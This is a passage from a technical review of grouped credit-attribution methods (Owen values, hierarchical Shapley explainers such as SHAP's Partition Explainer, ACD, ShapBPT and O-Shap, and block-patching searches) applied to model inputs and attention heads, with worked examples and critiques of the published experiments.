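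### Cost and sampling

In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, each head can be combined with 2^11 sets of other layers and 2^11 sets of other heads in its own layer. Its Owen value averages the effect of adding it to each of these 2^22 (about 4.2 million) combinations, compared with 2^143 for its Shapley value.

Many of the measurements count toward more than one head's Owen value. All 144 values together need about 100 million different patched sets. At 1,000 prompts per set and 1,000 runs per second, measuring every set would take about three years, so larger studies have to sample.

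*Fast-DataShapley* (2025), a method for valuing training examples, makes a similar saving with a slightly different calculation. To value one example, it treats the members of that example's group as separate players and each other group as one player. For a head in the 12-by-12 network, the game would have 23 players instead of 144. The method then computes an ordinary Shapley value in this smaller game, so an outside group can come between two members of the same group in an ordering. For the three redundant heads grouped as ab|c, a and b would each get 2 from their game, and c would get 3 from its own. These values sum to 7, although the total effect is 6.

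The simplest sampling method draws permitted orders at random. *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) describes the Owen value as a nested average, over orders of the groups and over orders within each group. An experimenter can therefore shuffle the 12 layers, shuffle the heads in each, and patch all 144 heads in turn. Each order takes 144 patched runs per prompt and yields one added effect per head. After 1,000 independent orders, the standard error for a head is about 3% of the standard deviation of its added effects, and quadrupling the number of orders halves that error.

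Running every sampled set on every prompt is also wasteful. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, study the same problem for input features, where each set requires an average over many rows of data. Drawing K sets and running each on K rows takes K² evaluations. They instead make each sample a joint random draw of other groups, members of the feature's own group and a row of data, so the number of evaluations is proportional to K. They prove that the error still falls in proportion to 1/√K. In a patching experiment, this would mean drawing a new pair of prompts along with each order.

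Another approach carries out the two steps separately. For each subset K of a group, the experimenter replaces the group with K and calculates K's Shapley value in the game with the other groups. These values define a second game among the group's members, whose Shapley values are the Owen values. Under ab|c, a and b are each worth 0 alone in this second game, while ab is worth 3, so a and b get 1.5 each.

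*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this approach for models of networks that change over time. Each event in the network is a group whose members are the event's features. For each of l sampled subsets of features, the method estimates the event's Shapley value from k random samples. It then divides the event's value among its features using KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by weighted regression. The total computation grows in proportion to k times l instead of exponentially with the numbers of events and features.

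*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives error bounds for simple random sampling and also examines stratified sampling, which divides the added effects into classes and samples from each. For the Owen value, each class could combine the position of a head's layer in the order with the head's position in the order within that layer, giving 144 equally probable classes for each head. Stratified sampling would help most if a head's added effect depends mainly on how much of the model the experimenter has already patched.

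Owen values can be computed exactly and efficiently for some games with a known structure. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (Szczepański, 2015) gives an algorithm for Owen values that measure the importance of nodes in a network with communities. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the network, even though computing Shapley values is often intractable. The algorithm relies on a formula for the value of each set of nodes. A researcher studying a language model usually has no such formula and has to run the model to find e(C).

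### A group's credit and the sum of its members' credits

When three or more components interact, the Shapley values of a group's members may not sum to the group Shapley value. For the redundant heads a and b, the individual Shapley values sum to 4, but the group Shapley value is 3. Their Owen values sum to 3. In every game, a group's Owen values sum to its group Shapley value, because the second step only divides the amount that the first step assigns to the group.

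The difference between 4 and 3 can matter in practice. Chen and colleagues consider a model of credit default with three inputs: the number of payments less than three months overdue, the number more than three months overdue, and income. The first two form a natural group. The applicant has no payments in the first category and 40 in the second. Either the second input or income alone is enough to push the model's output from about 0 to about 1. The Shapley values are therefore 0, ½ and ½, and the group of overdue payments gets ½ in total.

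Now suppose the bank records the total number of overdue payments instead of the number less than three months overdue. The information is the same, and an adjusted model gives the same predictions. But the two overdue-payment inputs are now both 40, and any one of the three inputs can push the output to about 1 by itself. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, so the total for overdue payments rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The group Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that no invertible re-encoding within a group can change it.

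The same should hold for any exact change of description inside a layer. If a researcher splits one direction in a layer's activations into two redundant features, the sum of the Shapley values of the layer's features may change, but the layer's group Shapley value will not. The Owen values of individual features can still change, because they depend on how many features share the layer's credit.

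Zheng and colleagues examine why group credit and member credit disagree, but their theorem uses a different definition of group credit. They write φ(G) for the credit of a group G and define it as the sum of

(|G| / |T|) · m(T)

over all interactions T that contain every member of G. The theorem is

sum of the members' Shapley values = φ(G) + sum of (|T ∩ G| / |T|) · m(T),

where the last sum includes only interactions with some members of G but not all of them, and |T ∩ G| is the number of members of G in T.

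The proof follows from equal sharing, which gives the members of G a combined share of |T ∩ G|/|T| of each m(T). If T contains all of G, this share is part of φ(G). If T contains only some members of G, the share is part of the second sum, which Zheng and colleagues call the conflict.

The theorem does not explain the difference between 4 and 3 in the three-head example. The table compares the three kinds of credit for the group ab when c is a separate head.

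| Non-zero interactions | Sum of Shapley values of a and b | Group Shapley value of ab | φ(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m(abc) = 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| m(a) = 1, m(b) = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| m(ab) = 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| m(ac) = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, no interaction contains only part of ab, so φ(ab) equals the sum of the members' Shapley values and there is no conflict under the theorem. But the group Shapley value is different, because the interaction has two members in one group and one in the other. In the second row, a and b contribute independently. The sum of their Shapley values equals the group Shapley value, but φ(ab) is 0, and under the theorem the whole effect of 2 is due to the conflict.

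φ(ab) therefore measures how much a and b act as a unit, and someone who wants to know the effect of removing both needs e(ab) instead. Zheng and colleagues propose accepting the conflict and reporting it separately, instead of adjusting one number to match the other. The separate amount then tells the user how much of the members' credit comes from interactions that ignore the group.

φ also depends on how the researcher writes down the interactions. Zheng and colleagues use two kinds. An AND interaction needs all its members intact, while an OR interaction needs only one of them. Three redundant heads form a single OR interaction of 6, which gives φ(ab) = 4. The same three heads can also be described entirely with AND interactions: +6 for each head, −6 for each pair and +6 for all three. In that case, φ(ab) is −6 + 4 = −2. The Shapley values are 2 in both descriptions. Zheng and colleagues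 choose the mixture of AND and OR interactions that makes the list as sparse as possible, so their group credit relies on that choice being sensible.

The score R rates a single member of a group by comparing the part of its Shapley value that comes from whole-group interactions with the part that comes from the rest. In the BERT film-review model, "mesmerizing" and "performances" score 0.690 and 0.677 as members of their phrase, while "rivaling" and "blair" score only 0.145 and 0.250. A second score, R′, adds the absolute values of the interactions. For "rivaling", R′ is 0.391 and R is 0.145, so positive and negative interactions must partly cancel in R.

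### Dependent inputs and stable explanations

Grouping can also make explanations more stable when inputs depend on each other. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of removing inputs from a model. The conditional method averages the model's output over the values the removed inputs usually have, given the remaining inputs. The marginal method draws the removed inputs without regard to the remaining ones, so it can produce combinations that never occur in the data.

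For example, suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and have a mean of zero. The models x₁, x₂ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ then make identical predictions on all real data. When both inputs are 1, the marginal Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1 for the second, and 101 and −100 for the third. The conditional method gives each input ½ in all three models. If x₁ and x₂ form one group, the group gets 1 for every model under both methods.

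Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Marginal explanations of single inputs can change by an unlimited amount when the model's predictions barely change. But if the groups are statistically independent, the conditional and marginal versions of the grouped game are the same, and the group explanations are stable. Owen values summed within each group are equally stable. To show that the two methods agree for summed Shapley values, they also assume the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.

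To find suitable groups, they cluster inputs by the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relations. Repeating this at different thresholds gives a tree of nested groups, for which they define recursive values. If the groups depend only weakly on each other, the conditional and marginal results approximately agree.

This stability holds only for the group totals. In the third model above, the marginal Owen values of x₁ and x₂ are still 101 and −100, although their total is only 1. The total better indicates which information predicts the outcome, while the separate values describe how this particular model computes its output. Miroshnikov and colleagues make a similar distinction and recommend the marginal method when the goal is to explain the model itself.

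Activation patching resembles the marginal method, because the experimenter replaces one head's activation without adjusting the other heads at the same layer to match. Patching related heads together avoids some unnatural combinations of activations. But the stability theorem would rarely apply to groups made of whole layers, because later layers take their input from earlier ones and so are not independent of them.

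### Comparisons of Owen and Shapley rankings

Two comparisons from 2026 differ on whether the choice of value matters. Naudot and colleagues built a small model that predicts a disease from symptoms such as fever and cough. The Owen and Shapley values rank the symptoms differently. Since the two values agree when only pairs interact, the model must contain interactions of three or more symptoms. These may not reflect anything medical, because Naudot and colleagues measure the predicted probability, and the nonlinearity of probability can create such interactions by itself.

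Naudot and colleagues' second example is a model that detects fraud in synthetic data. They group three of its inputs, a mismatched location, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN, because all three describe a suspicious login. This grouping changes how much credit each input receives. Treating the three as a single player measures the importance of the login evidence as a whole, but doesn't show which of the three signals the model relies on. They warn against comparing group scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game.

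Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, found much less difference in teams of language-model agents. Each team had four or five workers, sometimes with an additional agent to coordinate them, and worked on planning, office tasks, online research or programming. They measured the effect of removing agents, replacing their models or improving their prompts, and ranked the agents by several methods. These included the Myerson value, a version of the Shapley value that accounts for which agents can communicate. The Shapley, Owen and Myerson values gave similar rankings, with pairwise correlations of 0.76 to 1.0.

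The choice of method also made little difference to team performance when Lu and colleagues removed agents in ranked order. For teams on the planning task that communicated without a coordinator, the single score summarising performance ranged from 0.263 to 0.270 across the methods, with confidence intervals of about ±0.03.

The Shapley value differed more from the simpler method of removing one agent at a time than from the Owen value. In the office tasks, two agents had identical roles, so removing either one changed little, and the correlation between the Shapley and removal rankings fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. The Owen and Shapley values may have agreed so well partly because they divide the pairwise interaction between two duplicates in the same way. With at most six agents, there are also few ways for a large interaction to fall unevenly across groups. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small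 allow many more, so this agreement may not carry over to them.

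## Trees of pixels and words in input attribution

Input attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so methods for images usually group them. The groups often form a tree, with the whole input at the top, smaller and smaller blocks below it, and single pixels or words at the bottom. Researchers have built these trees in several ways, so input attribution is a good test of how much the choice of tree matters.

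The experimenter masks parts of the input, for example by painting pixels grey, instead of patching activations. The value v(K) is the output with only the parts in K visible, minus the output with everything masked. The interactions m follow from v in the usual way.

### The Partition Explainer

SHAP is a widely used software package that explains predictions with Shapley values. Its Partition Explainer computes nested Owen values, which divide credit between the blocks at each level of a tree before dividing it within them. When every block splits in two, the method works as follows:

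1. Run the model on the fully masked input and on the complete input. The difference is the total to divide.
2. Open the top block. Run the model with only its first half visible, then with only its second half visible.
3. Each half now has two added effects, one with the other half masked and one with it visible. Its credit is the average of the two. This leaves four tasks, each with a weight of ½.
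4. Open the task with the largest weighted effect in the same way, keeping the rest of the input as it was in that task. The weights halve again at each level.
5. Stop when only single pixels or words remain, or when the budget of runs is spent. Divide the credit of each unopened block equally among its members.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, who developed *ShapBPT*, write this as a recursion. Suppose a block T splits into T₁ and T₂, and Q is everything outside T that is visible. The credit of a pixel in T₁ is then

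Ω(Q, T) = ½ · Ω(Q, T₁) + ½ · Ω(Q and T₂, T₁).

Opening a block takes two runs and leaves four tasks one level down. A full tree with d levels of splits therefore takes a(d) = 4 · a(d − 1) + 2 runs, or ⅔ · (4^d − 1). A balanced tree over n features has log₂ n levels, so it takes ⅔ · (n² − 1) runs. This matches the quadratic run time that SHAP's documentation gives for balanced trees.

The tree must be balanced to keep the number of runs low. With 16 features, after the first two runs, a balanced tree takes 170 more, whereas a tree that splits off one feature at a time takes 65,534 more because it measures every possible set of features.

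Even when the number of runs grows only quadratically, attributing to single pixels takes too many. A balanced tree over 50,176 pixels would take about 1.9 billion runs, whereas the default budget in SHAP's *_partition.py* is 500. Opening four complete levels takes 170 runs and leaves 16 blocks of 3,136 pixels each, and a fifth level would bring the total to 682. The explainer goes deeper only where it finds large effects, so most pixels receive an equal share of a larger block's attribution.

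This search can miss effects that cancel. If a block contains the helper and the suppressor from the four-component example, with effects of +3 and −3, its total effect is zero and it goes to the back of the queue. If the budget runs out before the search splits that block, both components get zero credit.

The code also has a faster option that splits each block only once, with the rest of the input masked. This takes 2(n − 1) runs, or 30 for 16 features. The explainer then records the interaction between the two halves at their parent before passing it down to the members.

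### Three trees for a three-word phrase

Consider a model that scores the sentiment of the phrase "not very good". Suppose that "good" scores +3, "very" doubles the score and "not" reverses its sign. The phrase "very good" then scores +6, "not good" scores −3 and "not very good" scores −6. Any set of words without "good" scores 0. The non-zero interactions are

m(good) = 3, m(very, good) = 3, m(not, good) = −6, m(not, very, good) = −6.

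If the tree first separates "not" from "very good", "not" adds 0 when the other words are masked and −12 when they are visible, so its credit is the average, −6. The block "very good" adds +6 without "not" and −6 with it, so its credit is 0. Splitting the block then gives each word a credit of 0.

| Tree | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not \| very good | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| not very \| good | −4.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
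| not good \| very | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| No tree (Shapley value) | −5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All four rows use the same eight measurements. They differ only in how they divide the three-word interaction of −6, because the word that splits off first receives half of it. For longer inputs, the tree also determines which sets the explainer measures. With four words and the tree ab|cd, the explainer never measures ac, ad, bc or bd.

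The SHAP documentation notes that Owen and Shapley values are the same for linear models, so a complete calculation for such a model gives the same result under every tree. If the budget runs out first, however, the result still depends on which pixels share a block that has not yet been split.

For tabular data, SHAP builds its default tree from the correlations between features. These correlations describe the data rather than the model, which may combine two uncorrelated features or use only one of two correlated ones. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* tries several trees on a house-price model with eight features. One hand-made tree groups median income with population, and another groups median income, population and average occupancy. Computing exact Shapley values for about 100 houses took 10.06 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for a binary tree built in advance.

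The notebook describes the values from trees as close to the Shapley values. But its comparison chart covers a single house and plots the binary tree under both "custom" labels, so it shows neither hand-made tree. The notebook explains the closeness by saying that the explainer measures each feature's effect with all others masked and with all others visible, and that these two effects bound the feature's credit. The two effects don't always bound it. If a model outputs 1 when at least two of three features are visible and 0 otherwise, each feature adds 0 in both cases, but its Shapley value is 1/3.

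### Building the tree from the model's responses

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced an earlier method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which uses the model itself to build the tree. To score a group of words or pixels, ACD splits the activations at each layer into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that comes from everything else, without masking anything. The two parts always add up to the actual activation. A linear layer multiplies both parts by its weights and divides its bias between them in proportion to their size. At a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, β becomes ReLU(β) and γ becomes the rest of the ReLU's output. The group's score is the value of β at the model's output.

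ACD then builds the tree from the bottom:

1. Score every word separately, and select those with scores close to the highest.
2. Extend each selected group by one adjacent word, and calculate how much this raises the group's score.
3. Add the extensions with the largest increases to the tree.
4. Repeat until the tree covers the whole sentence.

We can apply this rule to the example phrase, using the scores above in place of ACD's own. "Good" has the highest score, so it comes first. Its only neighbour, "very", is added next, followed by "not". The tree therefore contains "good" at +3, "very good" at +6 and "not very good" at −6.

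The tree is more informative than the single-word credits. In the matching row of the table, "very" and "good" both get 0, as if the model ignored them, but the tree shows that the model builds a strongly positive phrase and then reverses it. ACD scores every block and never has to divide an interaction among single words.

Singh and colleagues call the increase in step 2 an interaction score, but it also includes the added word's own effect. A neighbour that contributes +5 on its own and interacts with nothing would join "good" before "very" does. The rule also favours positive interactions. The strongest two-word interaction in the example is −6, between "not" and "good". A rule that merged the strongest pair regardless of sign or position would produce the third tree in the table.

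ACD helped explain an error that an LSTM, an older type of language network, made on one film review. In the tree, "a great ensemble cast" correctly scored positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" correctly scored negative. The score became wrongly positive only when the two phrases merged, so the error came from how the network combined them.

In an ImageNet photograph of an ice hockey player, a VGG-16 network predicted "puck". The patch containing the puck did not distinguish "puck" from the network's other top guesses until ACD merged that patch with one showing the player's skates. The network had apparently learned to combine the two objects.

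Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to identify the more accurate of two models from explanations of the models' predictions. On ImageNet, the students did better than chance with only one of the four explanation methods, ACD, but its advantage over the others was not statistically significant (p-values of 0.07 to 0.15).

The choice of score affected the tree's stability. Singh and colleagues made small adversarial changes to images of handwritten digits and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree for the two versions of each image. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.76 for ACD, depending on the attack. When they kept ACD's merging rule but scored groups by masking them, the correlation fell to between 0.13 and 0.26.

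### ShapBPT: trees that follow the image

For images, the Partition Explainer normally cuts each block in half across its longer side. A cut can run straight through an object, and the explainer then needs many more cuts to separate the object from its background. Rashid and colleagues replace these fixed splits with a binary partition tree, which image-processing researchers originally developed to represent images at several scales. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance, defined as

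(colour range)² × area × √perimeter.

All three quantities refer to the merged region, and the squared colour range is summed over the red, green and blue channels. Regions of similar colour therefore merge early. The area term keeps the tree roughly balanced, which matters because unbalanced trees take more computation. The explainer then walks down the finished tree as before.

The model affects only which blocks the explainer splits, not how this tree is built, so the method works well when the boundaries that matter to the model are also colour boundaries. It is still more flexible than LIME, another common method, which divides the image into fixed segments and cannot split them later.

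Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven tasks:

- ImageNet-S50 photographs, with a ResNet50, two vision transformers and an artificial linear model (574 to 621 images each)
- object detection on 274 MS-COCO images
- recognition of hair colour and glasses in CelebA portraits
- detection of defects in 280 photographs of hazelnuts

They compared it with the fixed splits and LIME at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, and with gradient-based methods such as GradCAM where these applied. They used two scores that measure how the model's output changes as they add or remove pixels in order of credit. Two other scores measure intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the highlighted pixels and a human-drawn outline divided by the area the two cover together.

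ShapBPT outperformed the fixed splits on average on all four scores, but the results for individual tasks were more mixed. On ResNet50, the fixed splits did slightly better when pixels were added and worse when they were removed. GradCAM's IoU scores on that task were similar to ShapBPT's.

Changing the distance formula shows how much the tree matters when the budget is small. With 100 runs per image, removing the colour term lowered the best IoU by 24.4% and removing the perimeter term lowered it by 3.8%, with the model, the images and the rest of the method unchanged.

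The artificial model gives the clearest comparison because its correct explanation is known. Its output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. ShapBPT beat the fixed splits at every limit on model runs, and the fixed splits needed many more runs to reach similar scores. But the model is linear and has no interactions, so both trees would give identical values if the explainer split every block. The test therefore measures how quickly a tree isolates an object, not whether it divides interactions sensibly.

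In a user study, 20 graduate students each ranked four explanations for each of four images by how well the explanations helped them understand the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Fixed splits | 6% | 3.24 |

The difference between ShapBPT and the fixed splits was highly significant (p = 0.00008), but its differences from GradCAM and LIME were only marginally significant (p = 0.079 and 0.092). The students said they preferred ShapBPT because its maps were clear and crisp. They had no independent way to know which regions the model used, so the study measures how convincing an explanation looks more than whether it is correct.

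### O-Shap: consistency between levels

Zhou, Xiao and Weng argue in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that a tree must satisfy a consistency condition called the positive T-property. If the model assigns a region to a category, it must also assign every larger region containing that region to the same category. For example, a model that recognises a dog from its face should still recognise it when more of the picture is visible. Rectangular blocks can violate this condition, because a larger block may add enough background to change the prediction.

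Zhou and colleagues take the property from *Deep Hierarchical Semantic Segmentation* (2022), where it concerns labels for a single pixel. A pixel labeled "dog" must also be labeled "animal", because a dog is by definition an animal. Applied to regions, the property becomes a claim about how a model responds to more input, and that claim can be false.

In the example phrase, "good" has a positive score but the whole phrase has a negative one. Every tree has "good" at the bottom and the whole phrase at the top, so no tree can satisfy the property. The violation comes from "not", and a correct explanation should include its effect. The property fails whenever one part of the input reverses the prediction that another part supports.

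O-Shap builds its tree in four steps:

1. Find edges with the Canny detector, a standard algorithm that looks for sharp changes in brightness, and use the areas they enclose as the smallest segments.
2. Run the model on each segment alone, with the rest of the image masked, to get its score.
3. Merge adjacent segments with similar scores, then repeat with the larger segments until the whole image is one block. This typically takes four or five levels.
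4. Calculate nested Owen values on the resulting tree.

Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that this tree satisfies the T-property. The proof assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which leaves out any interaction between them. In the example, "not" scores 0 and "very good" scores 6, which average to 3, but "not very good" scores −6.

Similar scores also don't reliably show which parts the model combines. If we apply O-Shap's merging rule to the phrase, "not" and "very" merge first because both score 0 alone. This gives the second tree in the table, while ACD's rule gives the first. Both methods use the same measurements, but their trees differ because O-Shap merges parts with similar scores and ACD merges parts that score higher together.

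Zhou and colleagues make a related mistake about redundancy when they motivate O-Shap. They argue that the Shapley value would wrongly give zero credit to every pixel in a region where each pixel adds nothing while its neighbours are visible. The rule they cite applies only to a pixel that never adds anything, and a redundant pixel adds something when its neighbours are masked. In the same way, each of the three redundant heads had a Shapley value of 2 rather than zero.

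The experiments use five image datasets and one table of census data. The main results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet-S50 include the following, where higher values are better.

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Share of credit inside the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with a bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
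| F1 | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |

h-SHAP is an earlier hierarchical method with fixed segments. O-Shap has a clear lead on outlines, is nearly level with SHAP on the share of credit inside the object, and does worse than both on bounding boxes.

These numbers do not isolate the effect of the tree. That would require computing Owen values in the same way for rectangular blocks, segments based on colour and position, and O-Shap's segments. Zhou and colleagues make this comparison only with heatmaps of six images. They also list a measure of how predictions change when features are perturbed, but the main table has no results for it.

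The O-Shap paper estimates that a tree splitting 50 features into 2, 5 and 5 parts at successive levels needs 2¹² = 4,096 evaluations, compared with 2⁵⁰ without a tree. Computing all 50 values actually requires evaluating 9,724 different sets, which is still far fewer than 2⁵⁰. But for a 224 by 224 image with five balanced levels, the paper's formula gives about 10¹³ evaluations. O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per image on ResNet50, so the program must do far less than the full calculation.

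SHAP took 3.65 seconds and h-SHAP 0.48 seconds on the same task. When the image size rose from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256, SHAP's time increased 2.6-fold and O-Shap's tenfold. These increases do not fit the description of SHAP's running time as exponential and O-Shap's as polynomial, probably because SHAP also approximates the values.

### What the benchmarks reward

IoU is higher for explanations that look like human outlines, which is a reasonable test only if the model relies on the whole object and nothing else. Suppose the network that combined a puck with a player's skates relies on both equally, and the outlined puck covers 100 pixels while the skates cover 300. A correct explanation highlights all 400 pixels and gets an IoU of 0.25, while one that highlights only the puck gets an IoU of 1, the maximum.

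Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a model may classify an object from part of it or from something correlated with it. They argue that this doesn't bias their comparison, since all methods are scored against the same object outlines. But the comparison favors trees that follow the edges of objects, because these tend to produce explanations shaped like objects, whether or not the model uses those shapes.

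The census experiment in O-Shap has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues count it as a success that O-Shap's credits preserve the correlations between features. But if a model uses only one of two correlated features, an accurate attribution should give them different credit.

Scores based on the model's own response don't rely on outlines drawn by people, but they mostly test the ranking of the parts. In the table for "not very good", "not" is the most negative word in every row, so removing it first has the same effect whichever tree produced the ranking.

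A more direct test would use models with known interactions between separate regions, like the artificial functions that Zheng and colleagues used for their score Q. Neither ShapBPT's nor O-Shap's experiments include such a test. The Partition Explainer allows a check that takes less computation, because each time it splits a block, it already has the four outputs needed to calculate the interaction between the two halves. At the top of the three trees for the phrase, these interactions are −12 for not | very good, −9 for not very | good and −3 for not good | very.

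By this measure, the third tree is best because it keeps the strong interaction between "not" and "good" inside one block. But the −3 understates the interaction across the boundary, because it is the sum of +3 and −6, which partly cancel. The tree that is easiest to read as English also has the largest interaction at the top. The better choice depends on whether the user wants a readable account of the phrase or blocks that act independently.

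### From pixels to attention heads

The cost is also quadratic for a tree of network components. A balanced binary tree over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small requires about 15,000 patched sets. At 1,000 prompts per set and 1,000 runs per second, this would take about four hours, compared with about three years for exact Owen values with layers as groups. The tree saves time by allowing fewer combinations of heads than the Owen values do, so the effect of interactions among three or more heads on the result would depend on the tree.

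The risk of missing cancellation also applies to network components, and may be greater there. A block containing only heads L8H6 and L10H7, whose separate effects have opposite signs, would have an effect of 0.59, half that of L8H6 alone. An explainer that opens the blocks with the largest effects first would therefore give this block a lower priority than either head should have.

Dividing credit equally within an unopened block is harder to justify for heads than for pixels. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour usually belong to the same object, so giving them equal credit is often a good approximation. Heads in the same layer can do unrelated or opposite things, and the order in which they are numbered is arbitrary.

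Network components also have no equivalent of adjacency to limit the search. ACD needs to consider only a few extensions of each phrase, but any two of the 144 heads might belong together, which gives 10,296 possible first merges. Similarity between heads or features could replace similarity of colour, but O-Shap's rule shows that the model does not necessarily combine parts with similar scores.

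Heads can also act through one another, whereas masking one pixel leaves all other pixels unchanged.

Finally, a tree requires every component to belong to exactly one block at each level. This is a limitation even for images. Rashid and colleagues considered using Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, but its segments can overlap and do not form a hierarchy. An attention head that takes part in two mechanisms poses the same problem, because any tree must separate it from some of the heads it works with.

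## Patching blocks of nodes to find the important ones

Groups can also be a temporary aid for finding the few components with the largest effects. An experimenter can patch a whole block of components at once and look inside only if the block's effect is large. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested two such procedures as baselines for a faster method that uses gradients.

Here, a node is one component at one token position, so there are very many nodes. When Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens, its neurons alone form 2.7 billion nodes. Patching nodes one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each.

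### The Blocks and Hierarchical procedures

The simpler procedure, Blocks, has three steps:

1. Shuffle the nodes and divide them into blocks of a fixed size.
2. Patch each block as a whole and record the absolute value of its effect.
3. Open the block with the largest value and patch its nodes one at a time. Continue with the next largest until the budget of runs is used up.

Large blocks make step 3 expensive, and small ones make step 2 expensive. The second procedure, Hierarchical, avoids this trade-off by nesting small blocks inside larger ones:

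1. Shuffle the nodes and arrange them in a tree in which every block splits into three.
2. Put the top-level blocks in a queue.
3. Take the block with the highest priority and patch it. If it is a single node, record its effect. Otherwise add its three parts to the queue. Their priority is the block's effect or the block's own priority, whichever is lower.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

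Step 3 limits priority because a computer patches many blocks in one batch, including some that don't have the highest priority. With the limit, no block waits more than L batches longer than it would if the computer patched blocks one at a time, where L is the number of levels. But the limit also prolongs the effect of cancellation. Suppose a block has an effect of 1 because one part contributes 3 and another −2. Even after the search measures the 3, that part's pieces enter the queue with a priority of only 1.

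Both procedures assume that the effect of a set of nodes is approximately the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues call this the node additivity assumption. It implies that every interaction m(S) of two or more nodes is close to zero.

### How many runs a search takes

Suppose there are 100,000 nodes and only one has any effect. With blocks of size B, the search takes 100,000/B runs to test every block and up to B more to test the nodes in the block that has an effect. The total is smallest when these two amounts are equal, at B ≈ 316, which gives about 632 runs. Repeatedly splitting the nodes in half takes two runs at each of 17 levels, or 34 runs. Splitting them into three each time takes 33. Kramár and colleagues chose three because the number of runs for a k-way split is proportional to k/log k, which is smallest at k = e ≈ 2.72.

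With 100 important nodes in 100 different blocks, the search takes 100,000/B + 100B runs, where B is the block size. The best block size falls to about 32, which takes about 6,300 runs. Keeping the blocks of 316 would take about 32,000, so choosing a good size requires a rough idea of how many nodes are important. Halving needs at most about 2,250 runs and doesn't require choosing a block size. If about a quarter of all nodes were important, Blocks would save almost nothing at any size.

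These counts assume that the unimportant nodes have no effect. If they instead have small effects with random signs, the effects of 315 of them sum to about 18 times the typical size of one, and an important node's effect must be large enough to detect against that sum. Halving starts with blocks of 50,000 nodes, where the sum is about 224 times the typical effect. It therefore saves the most runs under the original assumption, but its first measurements are the least informative.

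### What the search misses

Like the Partition Explainer, both procedures can run out of budget before they search inside a block whose effects cancel, such as one with the helper (+3) and the suppressor (−3). Randomly shuffling the nodes into blocks of 316 a second time partly solves this, because two given nodes have only a 0.3% chance of sharing a block again. Measuring the new blocks takes about 316 more runs, and other nodes may now offset the helper or the suppressor.

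Redundancy causes a different failure. If two redundant nodes share a block, patching the block has a large effect, so the search opens it. But patching either node alone has no effect, so the search lists neither. Comparing the block's effect with the sum of its members' effects would reveal the redundancy, but Blocks ranks nodes only by their separate effects.

### Group screening and known signs

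Statisticians have used the same kind of search since 1943, when the economist Robert Dorfman proposed testing army recruits for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, because one man's healthy blood cannot cancel another man's infection. Later researchers applied the idea, known as group screening, to experiments with many input variables.

*Sequential bifurcation* (Bettonvil, 1989) applies a version of this approach to computer simulations. It assumes that the output is a sum of separate factor effects and that the experimenter knows the sign of each. In a simulated queue, for example, adding servers should reduce the waiting time. The experimenter labels the two settings of each factor "low" and "high" so that moving to "high" never lowers the output. All effects are then zero or positive, so if a group's total effect is below the threshold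 for importance, each member's effect must be too.

The method also needs only one new run per split, because the effect of the second half is the group's effect minus that of the first. In an example with 128 factors, it finds the three that matter in 16 runs. Bettonvil gives the largest number of runs that several methods need for 1,024 factors:

| Important factors | Two-stage group screening | Multi-stage group screening | Original sequential bifurcation (1962) | Bettonvil's version |
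|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 19 | 21 | 12 |
| 4 | 136 | 61 | 71 | 37 |
| 8 | 188 | 106 | 127 | 65 |

Two-stage group screening is essentially the Blocks procedure, and multi-stage screening resembles Hierarchical.

Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003), in *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, explain that they need to know the signs of the factors' effects because effects might otherwise cancel. They advise testing any factor of doubtful sign individually. They applied the method to a simulated supply chain of the telecoms company Ericsson and reduced 92 factors to a shortlist of 11 after running 21 scenarios five times each.

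*Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) describes a version of sequential bifurcation that prevents interactions between two factors from biasing the estimated group effects. It adds a mirror image of every run, with all high settings changed to low and all low settings to high. If the results differ from those of the ordinary method, interactions are present.

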